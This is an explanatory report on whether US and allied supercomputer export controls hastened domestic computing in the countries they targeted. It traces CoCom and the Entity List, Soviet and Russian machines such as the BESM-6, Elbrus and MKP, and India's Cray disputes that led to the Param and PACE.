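# Did supercomputer export controls speed up home-grown computing in the countries they targeted?

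## What was restricted, and how could a refusal speed up home-grown computing?

From the start of the Cold War to the 2010s, the United States and its allies limited sales of their fastest computers to the Soviet bloc, China, India and other countries. They used export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Several of the restricted countries later built fast computers of their own. People have long argued about whether the controls hastened that work or merely came before it. The argument has revived since 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. Critics of the chip controls cite the earlier machines as proof that refusing to sell computers or chips speeds up a rival's own development.

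Cray Research, then the world's leading maker of supercomputers, had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992, after officials in Washington had argued for two years about how to keep the computer away from weapons work. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a newspaper article published that March, quoted both a critic and a supporter of the export controls. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which opposed such sales, said, "The fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer vindicates our policy."

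Kjaer and Milhollin disagree less than it seems. Kjaer was counting competitors. Milhollin was looking at what India had to settle for, and compared the home-built machine to a pistol and the Cray to an assault rifle. A country could end up with a computer industry sooner and with worse computers in the meantime, in which case both were right. But both also took it for granted that the trouble over Cray machines was what made India build, and neither offered evidence for that. (Strictly, nobody refused this sale. "Refusal" here also covers delays that kill a deal and conditions that a buyer will not accept.)

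### What a supercomputer was, and why governments worried

A supercomputer, or high-performance computer, is one of the fastest machines of its time for scientific calculation. The usual measure of its speed is flops, or floating-point operations per second. A megaflops is a million flops and a gigaflops is a billion. The Cray-1, the classic machine of the 1970s, had a theoretical peak of 160 megaflops. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) describe traditional supercomputers as machines that were built in small numbers and cost tens of millions of dollars.

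Nuclear weapons were the main worry. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) gave nuclear weapons and missiles as the particular reason for control. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* warned that American supercomputers could help Israel design smaller, lighter warheads and Brazil reach its first nuclear test sooner.

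The technical case for the controls was narrower than the public one. The first American designers of nuclear weapons worked with mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was more than enough for a basic design. The common belief that designing any nuclear weapon took enormous computing power was "not and never was true", according to Goodman and colleagues. Later generations of weapon needed fast machines, but they also needed data from real explosions, without which no computer then on sale would have been enough. The worry therefore applied most to states that had already tested. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that such a state can use simulation to cut the number of further tests and to hide its progress.

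Codebreaking was the other traditional reason for control. The crudest way to attack a cipher is to try every possible key, and this work is easy to divide because each processor can search its own share of the keys without waiting for the rest. A network of ordinary workstations can therefore do much of what once took a supercomputer, and by 1995 Goodman and colleagues no longer accepted codebreaking as grounds for control. The computing power needed to design conventional weapons varied. Lockheed scientists estimated that a common minicomputer would have been just powerful enough to design the F-117A stealth aircraft, while designers of the later F-22 fighter used a Cray more than a thousand times as powerful.

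So a fast computer usually affected how good a weapon was, how soon a state had it and how many tests it took, rather than whether the state could have it at all. At best, the controls could mostly cause delay, so the charge that they sped up the other side is serious.

### The instruments, from CoCom to the Entity List

The oldest control regime was CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls on communist countries from 1949 to 1994. Its members, the NATO allies and later Japan, kept common lists of controlled goods, and the committee could block a member's sale. John Krige and Mario Daniels write in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023) that from the 1970s the American system mainly aimed to keep a lead of at least one technological generation, and that it covered know-how as well as goods.

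CoCom's controls did not cover sales to India, which was not communist. In the early 1980s, Japanese firms began to make supercomputers, so a buyer refused by the United States could now turn to Japan. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, reports complaints from American makers that Japan enforced the guidelines more loosely than the United States did.

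At first the two governments worked from a list naming the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold and counted any computer rated above 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) as a supercomputer. Officials calculated the rating from a machine's hardware specifications, using a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance. For scientific machines, the rating was roughly equal to megaflops. The formula did not account for software or for how well the machine ran actual programs. As computers got faster, the government had to keep raising the threshold. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures, new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, at least thirty times the 1991 threshold. The government could also require a safeguard plan from a buyer it did not fully trust, with conditions on access, logging and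 inspection.

Other rules depended on the customer. Under a 1990 initiative, the Commerce Department could require a licence for goods of any kind if it saw an unacceptable risk that the goods would end up in a weapons programme. In 1996 it set thresholds for China, India, Pakistan and Russia of 2,000 Mtops for military buyers and 7,000 for everyone else.

The Entity List, which followed in February 1997, names organisations to which exports need a licence that the government usually refuses. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (1997) had a single entry, Ben Gurion University in Israel, and covered only computers between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops. Later that year the Bureau's *BXA Facts Entities* (1997) added the main nuclear weapons laboratories of China and Russia and India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, and required a licence to send them any item under US export rules, including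 components. The Bureau of Industry and Security, as the agency is now called, has since widened the grounds for listing from weapons of mass destruction to national security and foreign policy in general. A 2025 rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

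### Four levels of home-grown

A computer can be home-grown, meaning made in the country itself, at one level and foreign at another. System design is the plan of the whole machine, including how many processors it has, how they exchange data, and how it stores results. Processor design is the layout of the circuits that do the arithmetic. Chip manufacture is the production of those circuits, often in another firm's factory abroad. Software includes the operating system, the tools that spread a program across many processors, and the scientific programs.

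Indian developers designed the Param system, the machine in the 1993 dispute, and wrote much of its software. Western firms designed and made its processors, the Intel i860 and the transputer, a chip with built-in communication links that made it easy to connect in large numbers. The Soviet Macro-Pipeline Processor, which passed its state tests around 1990, was entirely domestic, according to Goodman and colleagues. Its makers built four before they ran out of paying customers.

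Engineers in Russia, China and India chose to link many modest processors because their own chip industries could not make fast, reliable ones in quantity. Johnston cites a 1991 joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, which found that Russian industry had not yet matched Intel's 386, a processor then in practically every American desktop computer. Russian engineers had been designing multiprocessor systems since the early 1960s, though.

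A refusal affects some levels of computing technology and not others. A ban on Crays stopped the sale of finished systems but not of commodity parts, the processors and other components that sell in such large numbers that no government can in practice control their export. Engineers who could not buy the machine could still buy the parts, so they had a reason to learn system design but hardly any reason to build a chip factory.

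### How a refusal could speed up domestic work

Johnston lists huge start-up costs, economies of scale and the advantage of experience as barriers to new supercomputer makers. In an open market, a young Indian or Chinese maker would have had to compete with Cray for every customer. Where export controls kept Cray out, a local machine only had to be better than no supercomputer. By 1993, Auerbach reported, Indian machines were taking over the Indian market.

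A refusal can lead a government to fund domestic machines, since it has already set aside money for an import and its scientists are still waiting for a supercomputer. Auerbach puts India's appropriation for its own machines at $10 million, the price of the Cray. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) gives 370 million rupees and 300 human-years of work for the first Param, against as much as 300 million rupees for an advanced Cray. On those figures, building the Param cost more than buying a Cray, though India also gained a trained team.

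A refusal can also build political will. Kjaer thought the Cray was a better product, but not by enough to outweigh India's anger at giving up control over how its scientists used the machine. Such anger lets advocates of a domestic programme argue that the foreign supplier may refuse again, an argument that price comparisons would not give them. A refusal also redirects talent, because people who would have spent five years running an imported computer design one instead.

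### How a refusal could slow it

Scientists who never work on a fast machine do not learn how to frame problems for it. Goodman and colleagues call the long experience of American users "a strategic asset" that other countries could not easily copy. This experience mattered most with parallel machines, because users often had to rewrite their programs to run at a decent speed. India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which made the Param, had more than a hundred software developers doing this kind of work.

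Even without export controls, foreign computer builders got parts late because American builders saw chip makers' technical information and early production runs first. Goodman and colleagues expected this to keep non-Western machines months or years behind. Controls on know-how and tools go further. Krige and Daniels note that the recent American rules restrict the help that US persons may give to advanced Chinese chip factories, so the factories lose experienced engineers as well as equipment.

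Export controls can also reduce government support for domestic computing, as they seem to have done for supercomputers in China. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Chinese government funded computing niches where its firms could export, and imported the technology they could not make. Supercomputers did not fit this plan, because Chinese firms could not compete in them and Western governments restricted their sale. According to Goodman and colleagues, the Chinese government therefore supported supercomputing piecemeal, mostly through basic research.

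Whether a refusal speeds up or slows down home-grown computing probably depends on what the country can still buy. A country that is refused a finished supercomputer but can buy good processors loses some years and learns system design by building its own machine. If it can't buy good processors either, it has to start with chip manufacture, which takes longest to learn and where outside help is most valuable.

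### Lag, the counterfactual and a worked example

In this report, lag is the number of years between the first machine of a given speed anywhere and the first comparable home-grown machine in the restricted country. A refusal sped up home-grown computing if the lag was shorter than in the counterfactual, where there was no refusal. A shorter lag does not necessarily mean the country had more computing power, because imported machines also add to that total.

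A hypothetical country shows how far the two can diverge. Its ordinary computers have a combined speed of 1 gigaflops. If the supplier agrees to sell, the country imports a 10-gigaflops machine in year 1 and a 30-gigaflops machine in year 5. Its engineers, under no pressure, finish their first supercomputer, a 20-gigaflops machine, in year 8. If the supplier refuses, the engineers start at once and finish a 4-gigaflops machine in year 4, a 16-gigaflops machine in year 7 and a 30-gigaflops machine in year 10. In both cases, every machine stays in service.

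| Year | Total if the sale goes through (gigaflops) | Total if the supplier refuses (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 |
| 5–6 | 41 | 5 |
| 7 | 41 | 21 |
| 8–9 | 61 | 21 |
| 10 | 61 | 51 |

The refusal brings the first home-grown supercomputer forward by four years, but the country still has less computing power in each of the ten years than it would have had without the refusal. Over the decade, it has a total of 132 gigaflops-years of computing instead of 350, or about 38% as much.

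The refusal's effect on the lag depends on the speed chosen, so a critic and a defender of the policy could each quote a true figure. Suppose the first 4-gigaflops machine anywhere appeared in year 0 and the first 20-gigaflops machine in year 3. At 4 gigaflops, the refusal cuts the lag from eight years to four. At 20 gigaflops, it lengthens the lag from five years to seven, because the engineers spent the early years on small machines.

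The effect of a refusal also depends on the time horizon. In year 1, the refused country has 9% of the computing power it would have had without the refusal, and by year 10 it has 84%. If its last machine had reached 45 gigaflops instead of 30, it would have had more computing power in year 10 than without the refusal. A critic can concede the early losses and still argue that the policy fails in the long run, which can be settled only with figures for the later years.

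Published speeds for a real machine can differ by a factor of four, enough to change an estimated lag by years. For the Param 8600, Goodman and colleagues give a peak of 1.5 gigaflops with 64 processors. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) repeats a trade bulletin's figure of 6 gigaflops for a version with 256 parallel and 64 sequential processors. Both figures are theoretical peaks, which parallel machines of the time rarely came near on real problems.

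### What it would take to credit the refusal

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A refusal cannot have started a programme that was already under way, though it may have helped the programme grow. Goodman and colleagues trace parallel computing in India to a four-processor machine of 1986, the MH1, and date the serious efforts to the late 1980s. Param appeared in October 1991, according to the bulletin that Halan posted. That was fourteen months before India gave up on the Cray for Bangalore, so the collapse of that sale cannot have led to Param, though earlier disputes over licences might have.

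Budgets are better evidence of a speed-up than announcements are. The relevant figure is new money after the refusal, excluding what the government already planned to spend and what it moved from another computing project.

Stated motives deserve some skepticism. Governments like to present a programme as an answer to foreign bullying, and companies that want looser controls like to say that controls backfire. Kjaer was speaking for the firm that had lost the sale. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* says Indian nuclear and defence laboratories built their own supercomputers because the United States had barred Crays from space and nuclear research. That may well be true, but the article's only evidence is the order of events. Documents written before the decision to build would be better evidence than interviews given after the machine worked. Goodman and colleagues also say that Indian scientists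 resented both the export conditions and the high price of foreign supercomputers, and they would have faced that price even without controls.

The remaining option is to compare a restricted country's computing with work already under way there, and with computing in countries that could buy what they liked. The i860 came on the market around 1989, and builders everywhere began to join cheap processors into fast machines. Universities in Canada, Britain and Germany were free to buy Crays, but Auerbach reported that some were among the first 14 buyers of the Param, which cost $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray.

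## What did the Soviet Union and Russia build under restriction?

For most of the Cold War, Soviet engineers could seldom get Crays or Intel processors, while Indian engineers who could not get a Cray could still buy Intel processors. CoCom's members controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries until the mid-1980s, making these restrictions the longest and strictest of the cases. Much of what outsiders know about Soviet machines comes from the CIA and from a group of American researchers around Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott, who knew many of the designers.

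Soviet computing began before CoCom's embargo. According to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979), Soviet officials tried to buy ENIAC, the American machine of 1946 that was the first large electronic digital computer. In 1948, a year before CoCom was founded, Soviet engineers began work on a computer of their own, the MESM, and had it running in 1951. The first machine of the same type, the British EDSAC, dates from 1949, so Soviet computing began about two years behind.

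### Original designs

The Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow was the main Soviet developer of fast computers. Its BESM-6, developed in 1964, carried out about a million instructions a second, and factories built between 150 and 200 by 1977. Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott (1989), in *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*, still described it as the backbone of Soviet scientific computing. Users had programs for it and technicians who could repair it, and there were too few newer machines to replace it.

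The institute's next big project, the Elbrus series, connected up to ten processors to a shared memory to compensate for weak Soviet chips. The Elbrus was only partly original. Its internal organisation resembled that of the Burroughs B6700, an American computer of 1970, though *The institute of precision mechanics and computer technology and the El'brus family* also credits the designers with their own innovations.

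The Elbrus-1 of 1979 was rated at 12 million operations a second with ten processors, but few customers seem to have had close to ten. The CIA's declassified *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) cites a 1982 source who knew of only one Elbrus-1 with as many as two processors. The Soviet brochure gave 1.5 million operations a second for a single processor, hardly better than a BESM-6, and the CIA thought even that was optimistic. The institute also offered an Elbrus processor that ran BESM-6 programs, and Goodman and colleagues suspected in 1989 that many Elbrus sites used it more than any other.

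The Elbrus-2 followed in the mid-1980s and reached 94 megaflops with ten processors. The 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues calls it the most powerful machine that Soviet industry put into series production, but only three or four may have been in use by 1989.

After the success of the Cray-1, the institute also began the MKP, or Macro-Pipeline Processor, a vector machine that passes long rows of numbers through its arithmetic units like an assembly line. (Wolcott (1993), in *Soviet Advanced Technology*, calls it the Modular Pipeline Processor and treats the macro-pipeline machines as a separate family.) *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper with three Russian co-authors, gives its speed as 1 gigaflops in 1990. Its makers had plenty of political support, since Mikhail Gorbachev had called supercomputers a "top priority task" in 1987, and by 1989 about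 a dozen high-speed projects were under way across the country.

### Copying IBM

Most of the Soviet economy needed computers for record-keeping rather than supercomputers. By the early 1960s, planners wanted a family of compatible models, so that a railway yard that outgrew one computer could move its programs to a bigger one. The first Soviet family, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program and poorly suited to record-keeping. Goodman doubts that factories ever made more than 1,000 of them. IBM released its System/360 at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

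The Soviet Union and its East European allies therefore copied IBM's System/360, in a programme called the ES series, or Ryad. Some of those involved wanted an Eastern design, partly out of national pride, but East Germany was already working on an IBM-compatible machine and argued for IBM's design. A large part of the case for copying was that a compatible computer could run programs on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years. No embargo could have kept those programs out, because thousands of IBM customers around the world had them.

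The engineers had to design and manufacture all the hardware themselves, because they reproduced the way IBM's machines behaved without copying their circuits part for part. This took them about as long as it had taken IBM. Some delay was also planned, since they had waited to see which Western product succeeded before they began. By the CIA's count, the first ES models arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. The second generation, modelled on IBM's System/370, was also seven to eight years late.

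### How far behind

For the scientific machines, the lag comes out as follows.

| Soviet machine | Speed | First comparable machine elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6, 1965 | 1 million instructions a second | IBM Stretch, 1961 | about 4 years |
| Elbrus-2, about 1985 | 94 megaflops | Cray-1, 1976 (160 megaflops) | at least 9 years |
| MKP, 1990 | 1 gigaflops | Cray-2, 1985 (1.9 gigaflops) | about 5 years |

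The dates mark first production or delivery, except the MKP's date of 1990, which is when it passed its state tests. The lag given for the Elbrus-2 is a low estimate. It would be eleven years if counted from Control Data's STAR-100, which had a theoretical peak of 100 megaflops in 1974, although its users seldom got near that speed.

The Soviet lag, measured in years, at least doubled between the 1960s and the 1980s. It then seems to have shrunk, but mostly because the frontier was moving faster, so the same gap in speed took fewer years to cross. The Soviet machines were still almost as far below the frontier as before. In 1985 the Cray-2 was about twenty times as fast as the Elbrus-2. In 1991, a year after the MKP passed its tests, Cray's newest machine had a peak of 16 gigaflops, sixteen times the MKP's. The whole country had only four MKPs, so very few scientists can have benefited from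 them.

In its assessment, subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", the CIA put the American lead at four to six years in microprocessors and about ten in high-performance disks, and expected the lead to grow by one to three years by 1986. These figures compare the dates on which equivalent products first reached customers. Accounting for the quantity and quality of production would have added several more years. An American market research firm estimated that companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

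### What held Soviet computers back

The CIA gave nine reasons for the lag, and the embargo was not among them. Managers with quotas to meet gained little by risking a new technology. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and officials worried about what citizens might do with computers. Yet in the same assessment, the CIA expected future progress to depend heavily on Western and Japanese hardware and software, bought or stolen. If that was right, restricting access must have slowed Soviet computing somewhat.

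A factory in Yerevan suggests that access to foreign technology could achieve little on its own. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete plant for making plated-wire memory, a type that keeps its data when the power goes off. The firm stopped making this memory itself that same year. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5% of its capacity. According to the CIA, the Japanese equipment was fine, and the shortfall came from the poor quality of Soviet base metals.

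The Soviet government also kept Western technology out. Goodman and colleagues point out in their 1994 paper that it forbade designers to use Western components. The builders of the Elbrus therefore could not have designed it around Intel chips even if CoCom had let Intel sell them. Travel restrictions stopped most Soviet specialists from meeting Western ones. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the Soviet specialists got less foreign technology than they could have and did not use it particularly well.

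That left designers with Soviet chips. Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western manufacturers were putting over a million on one. The embargo probably did the most harm here, if it did any, because CoCom restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips. But Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. The report called export controls only "possibly" a factor and attributed the gap more to Soviet production and management.

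Rivalry between ministries made matters worse. The Academy of Sciences designed many of the fast machines but had no factories, so an industrial ministry had to build them, often after reworking large parts of the design. The ministries that built computers depended on the electronics ministry for chips and other components. In the early 1980s, the electronics ministry decided to make and sell its own minicomputers, in competition with one of those ministries.

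The decision to copy is the hardest of these causes to judge. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites the historian Chris Miller's argument that copying condemned the Soviet Union to permanent backwardness, because the West had moved on by the time a copy was working. The ES mainframes fit this argument well, but the Elbrus-2 was at least as late as they were, even though it was not a copy of a Cray. Copying may still have harmed the original designs indirectly. The Academy had been prominent in computer development in the 1960s and lost that position once the ES programme began.

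On this evidence, the Soviet Union would have lagged even without the embargo, which probably added to the lag in chips. There is hardly any sign that the embargo sped up Soviet computing. It protected Soviet designers from foreign competition, and they explored almost as many kinds of parallel machine as the West did. In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues praised that breadth but found few usable machines.

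### Did CoCom work?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom leaked badly but that the leaks hardly mattered, because the Soviet Union got most of the technology it needed and then failed to absorb it. The KGB set up a directorate for acquiring Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working on this worldwide. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75% of its militarily significant Western technology through the intelligence services. CoCom's own members also requested thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s.

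Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, look at much the same history and conclude of the embargo that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They do not dispute the smuggling, and they add detail on the waste. A truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer, sometimes through different intelligence agencies. This is evidence that the Soviet system worked badly, but it does not show how much the embargo contributed.

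The better evidence that CoCom's controls worked concerns supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues judged in 1995 that controls on fast computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of a restricted country secretly obtaining and using one. This is compatible with leaks of other hardware, because a Cray was much easier to control than a commodity part. Cray delivered about seven machines a year between 1976 and 1984, and each took considerable effort to install, so the company and the US government could easily keep track of them.

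There are only crude estimates of whether stopping Crays kept the Soviet Union behind. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, said in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but not how much of the lead was due to them. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno use that figure to show how much technology got past the controls. It also counts against their claim about absorption, because stolen technology could not have cut the lead by about six years if Soviet engineers had been unable to use it. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology imports, may reconcile the two. It found that Soviet engineers learned most from foreign technology in fields where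 they were already strong, which were mostly military. The embargo may therefore have mattered more for weapons than for the civilian economy.

Western Europe had full access to American computers, and according to Goodman, most of its manufacturers had trouble competing with American firms even in their home markets. This suggests that if the Soviet Union had been able to buy computers freely, and had chosen to, it would probably have had more and better machines but fewer designers of its own.

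### Russia after 1991

After the restrictions loosened, nearly all the Soviet supercomputer projects ended or continued without enough money to build anything. Around 1990 Moscow relaxed its ban on foreign parts, and Western processors became easier to buy. By the mid-1990s even Russian weapons laboratories had American machines. Boris Babayan, who had led the Elbrus programme, began working in Moscow under contract to the American firm Sun Microsystems. The institute that had built the BESM-6 stopped developing fast computers.

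Foreign competition was only partly responsible for this, because customers had also vanished as military orders fell sharply and the economy shrank. According to Goodman and colleagues (1994), few Russian organisations could afford a Western workstation either. The MKP might have failed even in a closed market.

Still, foreign parts soon made higher peak speeds possible. By 1995 the Kvant research institute in Moscow offered a machine with 32 Intel i860 processors. Boards on sale at the time got 60 to 80 megaflops from each i860, so Kvant's machine had a theoretical peak of about 2 gigaflops. That is twice the 1994 paper's figure for the MKP, which the Soviet Union's leading institute had spent years developing from domestic parts. Some Russian groups also imported small parallel machines from India.

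T-Platforms, a Moscow company founded in 2002, took this approach furthest. It built the Lomonosov supercomputer for Moscow State University with American processors, and only the system design was Russian. By 2011 the machine had a theoretical peak of about 1.3 petaflops. IBM's Roadrunner had reached that speed in 2008, so Lomonosov was about three years behind, a shorter lag than for any machine in the table above.

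In March 2013 the US Commerce Department put T-Platforms on the Entity List, saying it had developed computers for military users and for nuclear research. The department removed the company at the end of the year, and in 2014 T-Platforms delivered Lomonosov-2, again with American processors. Nine months was too short to show whether a lasting ban would have pushed the firm towards Russian chips. T-Platforms had already set up a processor company, Baikal Electronics, in 2012, so the listing cannot have prompted that decision.

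Russian processor design survived the 1990s, partly thanks to Babayan's team. Diefendorff (1999) reported that the team, by then a private company, was developing the E2k, a processor that Babayan expected to outperform Intel's next design while using less power and less silicon. Later Elbrus processors descend from the E2k. By 2022, the Taiwanese company TSMC was manufacturing both the Elbrus and Baikal chips, which were designed in Russia.

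After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its partners, including Taiwan, restricted chip exports to Russia, and TSMC stopped supplying the designers of the Elbrus and Baikal processors. TSMC had been making their main chips at 28 nanometres. Russia's main domestic alternative was the Mikron plant near Moscow, whose most advanced volume process had features of 90 nanometres. Leading factories had introduced the 90-nanometre process around 2004 and the 28-nanometre one around 2011, so switching to Mikron meant going back about seven years in manufacturing. The designers would also have had to lay out each processor again, with room for roughly a tenth as many transistors in the same area.

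## Did the trouble over Cray machines create India's supercomputers?

India tried to buy American supercomputers twice. Its weather service got a Cray in 1989, after a long argument about which model India could have and on what conditions. The other sale, to the Indian Institute of Science, collapsed in December 1992. Popular accounts merge the two sales into one story, in which the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer and India built its own. For example, Kuvelkar (2019), in *Supercomputing in India*, a lecture from the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), says the government founded C-DAC, the maker of the Param, in 1988 after the United States had denied the sale. The dates do not fit that account, because the sale that failed collapsed four years after C-DAC was founded.

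### The two sales

India was already short of large computers by the 1980s. In his memoir *Parallel Computers* (1996), Venkataraman, a physicist who ran one of the Indian projects, puts part of the blame on the United States, which became reluctant to sell big machines after India's 1974 nuclear test. He also blames a lack of foreign currency, pressure to buy from a state-owned Indian firm, and officials who knew little about computing.

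In the mid-1980s Rajiv Gandhi's government wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Talks with Washington were deadlocked for about a year. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, negotiators reached a tentative deal on safeguards in December 1986, but India still wanted one of the latest models and was also considering a Japanese machine. N. Seshagiri, the government's head of computer development, said India would not pull an older model out of "the garbage pit".

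President Reagan accepted the safeguards in a letter that reached Gandhi on 25 March 1987 (National Security Archive, 1987). Two days later Reuters reported that Indian officials had reacted coolly to news that the machine on offer was weaker than the one they had requested. India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24. In October the two governments signed an agreement for the one-processor X-MP/14, priced at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In November a minister told the upper house of parliament that the larger model was "not considered releasable" and that the smaller one had identical processors and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987).

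Sources disagree about when this machine arrived. Goodman and colleagues give 1986, before the two governments had agreed on the sale. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) puts the purchase about 15 years before the article, in roughly 1979, when Cray had not yet built an X-MP. The buyer, the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), says the machine was dedicated on 25 March 1989, which is the only one of these dates that fits the agreements.

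Cray built the machine for the later Bangalore sale around 1990, while officials in Washington were still arguing over the licence. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project argued against the sale in The Washington Post (1990). By his count, India met none of the Commerce Department's five criteria for such sales, which included membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers at the institute studied stresses on rocket bodies, and he doubted that inspectors could tell permitted calculations from missile work. By his account, the Commerce and State Departments were pushing for the sale and even the Pentagon had come to support it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still opposed it, with help from the Energy Department.

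When India withdrew, the computer's technology was about ten years old, and Cray could not find another buyer. Soon afterwards, in 1994, IBM installed a machine at the institute that ran at 1.4 billion operations a second, roughly six times the peak speed of one X-MP processor. The Commerce Department had licensed it, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998). The institute lost about four years' use of an American supercomputer because of the dispute.

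### What the order of events allows

| Date | Cray sales | Indian projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Talks on the weather machine deadlocked until December | Flosolver and MH1 built |
| March 1987 | United States ready to sell, but a smaller model | Defence officials propose the PACE computer |
| October 1987 | Agreement on the X-MP/14 | Government decides during the year on a national supercomputing mission |
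| August 1988 | Weather machine not yet delivered | C-DAC starts work; PACE gets formal approval |
| March 1989 | X-MP/14 enters service | C-DAC at work on the Param |
| 1990 | Cray builds the Bangalore machine | 64-processor Param prototype |
| Mid-1991 | Bangalore sale stalled | Param 8000 |
| 1992 | India abandons the Bangalore sale in December | Param 8600 |

The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore built Flosolver. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, calls it the first Indian parallel computer, while Goodman and colleagues thought that was probably the MH1. Both had four Intel 8086 processors. Patnaik attributes Flosolver to the laboratory's need for more power than its old Univac could provide and to the example of similar machines abroad. The United States had not yet refused India the X-MP/24, so that decision cannot have prompted either project,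 though the general shortage of computers may have. Parallel computing was already attracting official interest, and The Times of India published *Parallel Computing a New Thrust Area* (1986) the same year.

Patnaik gives two main motives for C-DAC: the delays in getting the X-MP, and a belief that Indian engineers could do the job themselves. Delay is a more plausible motive than denial, because the government had secured a Cray ten months before it founded C-DAC, and it wanted both. The trouble over the Cray probably mattered most for funding. Roddam Narasimha, a former director of the aerospace laboratory, said in 1993 that Flosolver was to have been India's first parallel supercomputer but that the laboratory could not get funds for it. India had the engineers and the idea in 1986, and by 1988, after the argument over the Cray, it also had a budget. This timing suggests that the argument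 helped to secure the money, but cheap processors were also getting much faster in those two years, which made a parallel machine a better investment.

PACE, a less famous machine than the Param, is the clearest case of a refusal leading to a computer. Venkataraman recalls visiting V. S. Arunachalam, the defence minister's scientific adviser, in March 1987. Arunachalam needed a supercomputer to design a fighter aircraft, told him that "the CRAY is not available to us", and asked him to start a parallel computer programme. That month Reagan was approving a Cray for India, but only for the weather service, and the conditions of the sale barred defence engineers from using it. Venkataraman was writing nine years later, but he names the people and the month, and he moved to the defence laboratories in December 1987 to start work.

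The Bangalore sale collapsed too late to explain any of this. Auerbach writes that India appropriated $10 million after tiring of licensing battles. This must be the C-DAC money of 1988, which the government had committed before Cray built the Bangalore machine. The dollar figure is also too low. Kuvelkar gives C-DAC's first budget as 300 million rupees and Patnaik as 375 million. At the 1993 exchange rate, 300 million rupees was about $10 million, but the rupee had lost half its value since 1988. When the government committed the money, the budget was worth $21 million to $27 million, slightly more than the price of the weather service's Cray.

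### How the Param worked

An X-MP had one or a few very fast processors that all used the same memory. The Param had up to 256 slow ones, each with its own memory, and a programmer had to divide every problem among them. The processors couldn't read each other's memory, so they shared data by sending messages. In a weather forecast, for example, each processor might calculate the next few minutes of weather for one patch of the map, then send the values along the patch's edges to the processors handling the neighboring patches, which needed them for the next step.

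Transputers, made by the British firm Inmos, suited this design because each had four built-in communication links. Each transputer in the Param 8000 had a peak speed of 4.25 megaflops, so 256 of them had a combined peak of about 1 gigaflops. C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full machine in mid-1991.

By early 1992 the transputer was too slow, so C-DAC used Intel's i860 for arithmetic in the Param 8600. Each i860 had a claimed peak of 60 megaflops and was attached to four transputers, which carried the messages. C-DAC kept the same programming environment, Paras, so users could move their programs across easily.

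Adding processors helped less than the peak figures suggest. Processors take time to exchange messages, and some parts of a program cannot run in parallel. If 1% of the work has to run on a single processor, 256 processors finish the job only about 72 times as fast as one. Patnaik reports that the 256-processor Param 8000 sustained 100 to 200 megaflops on real applications, or 10–20% of its peak.

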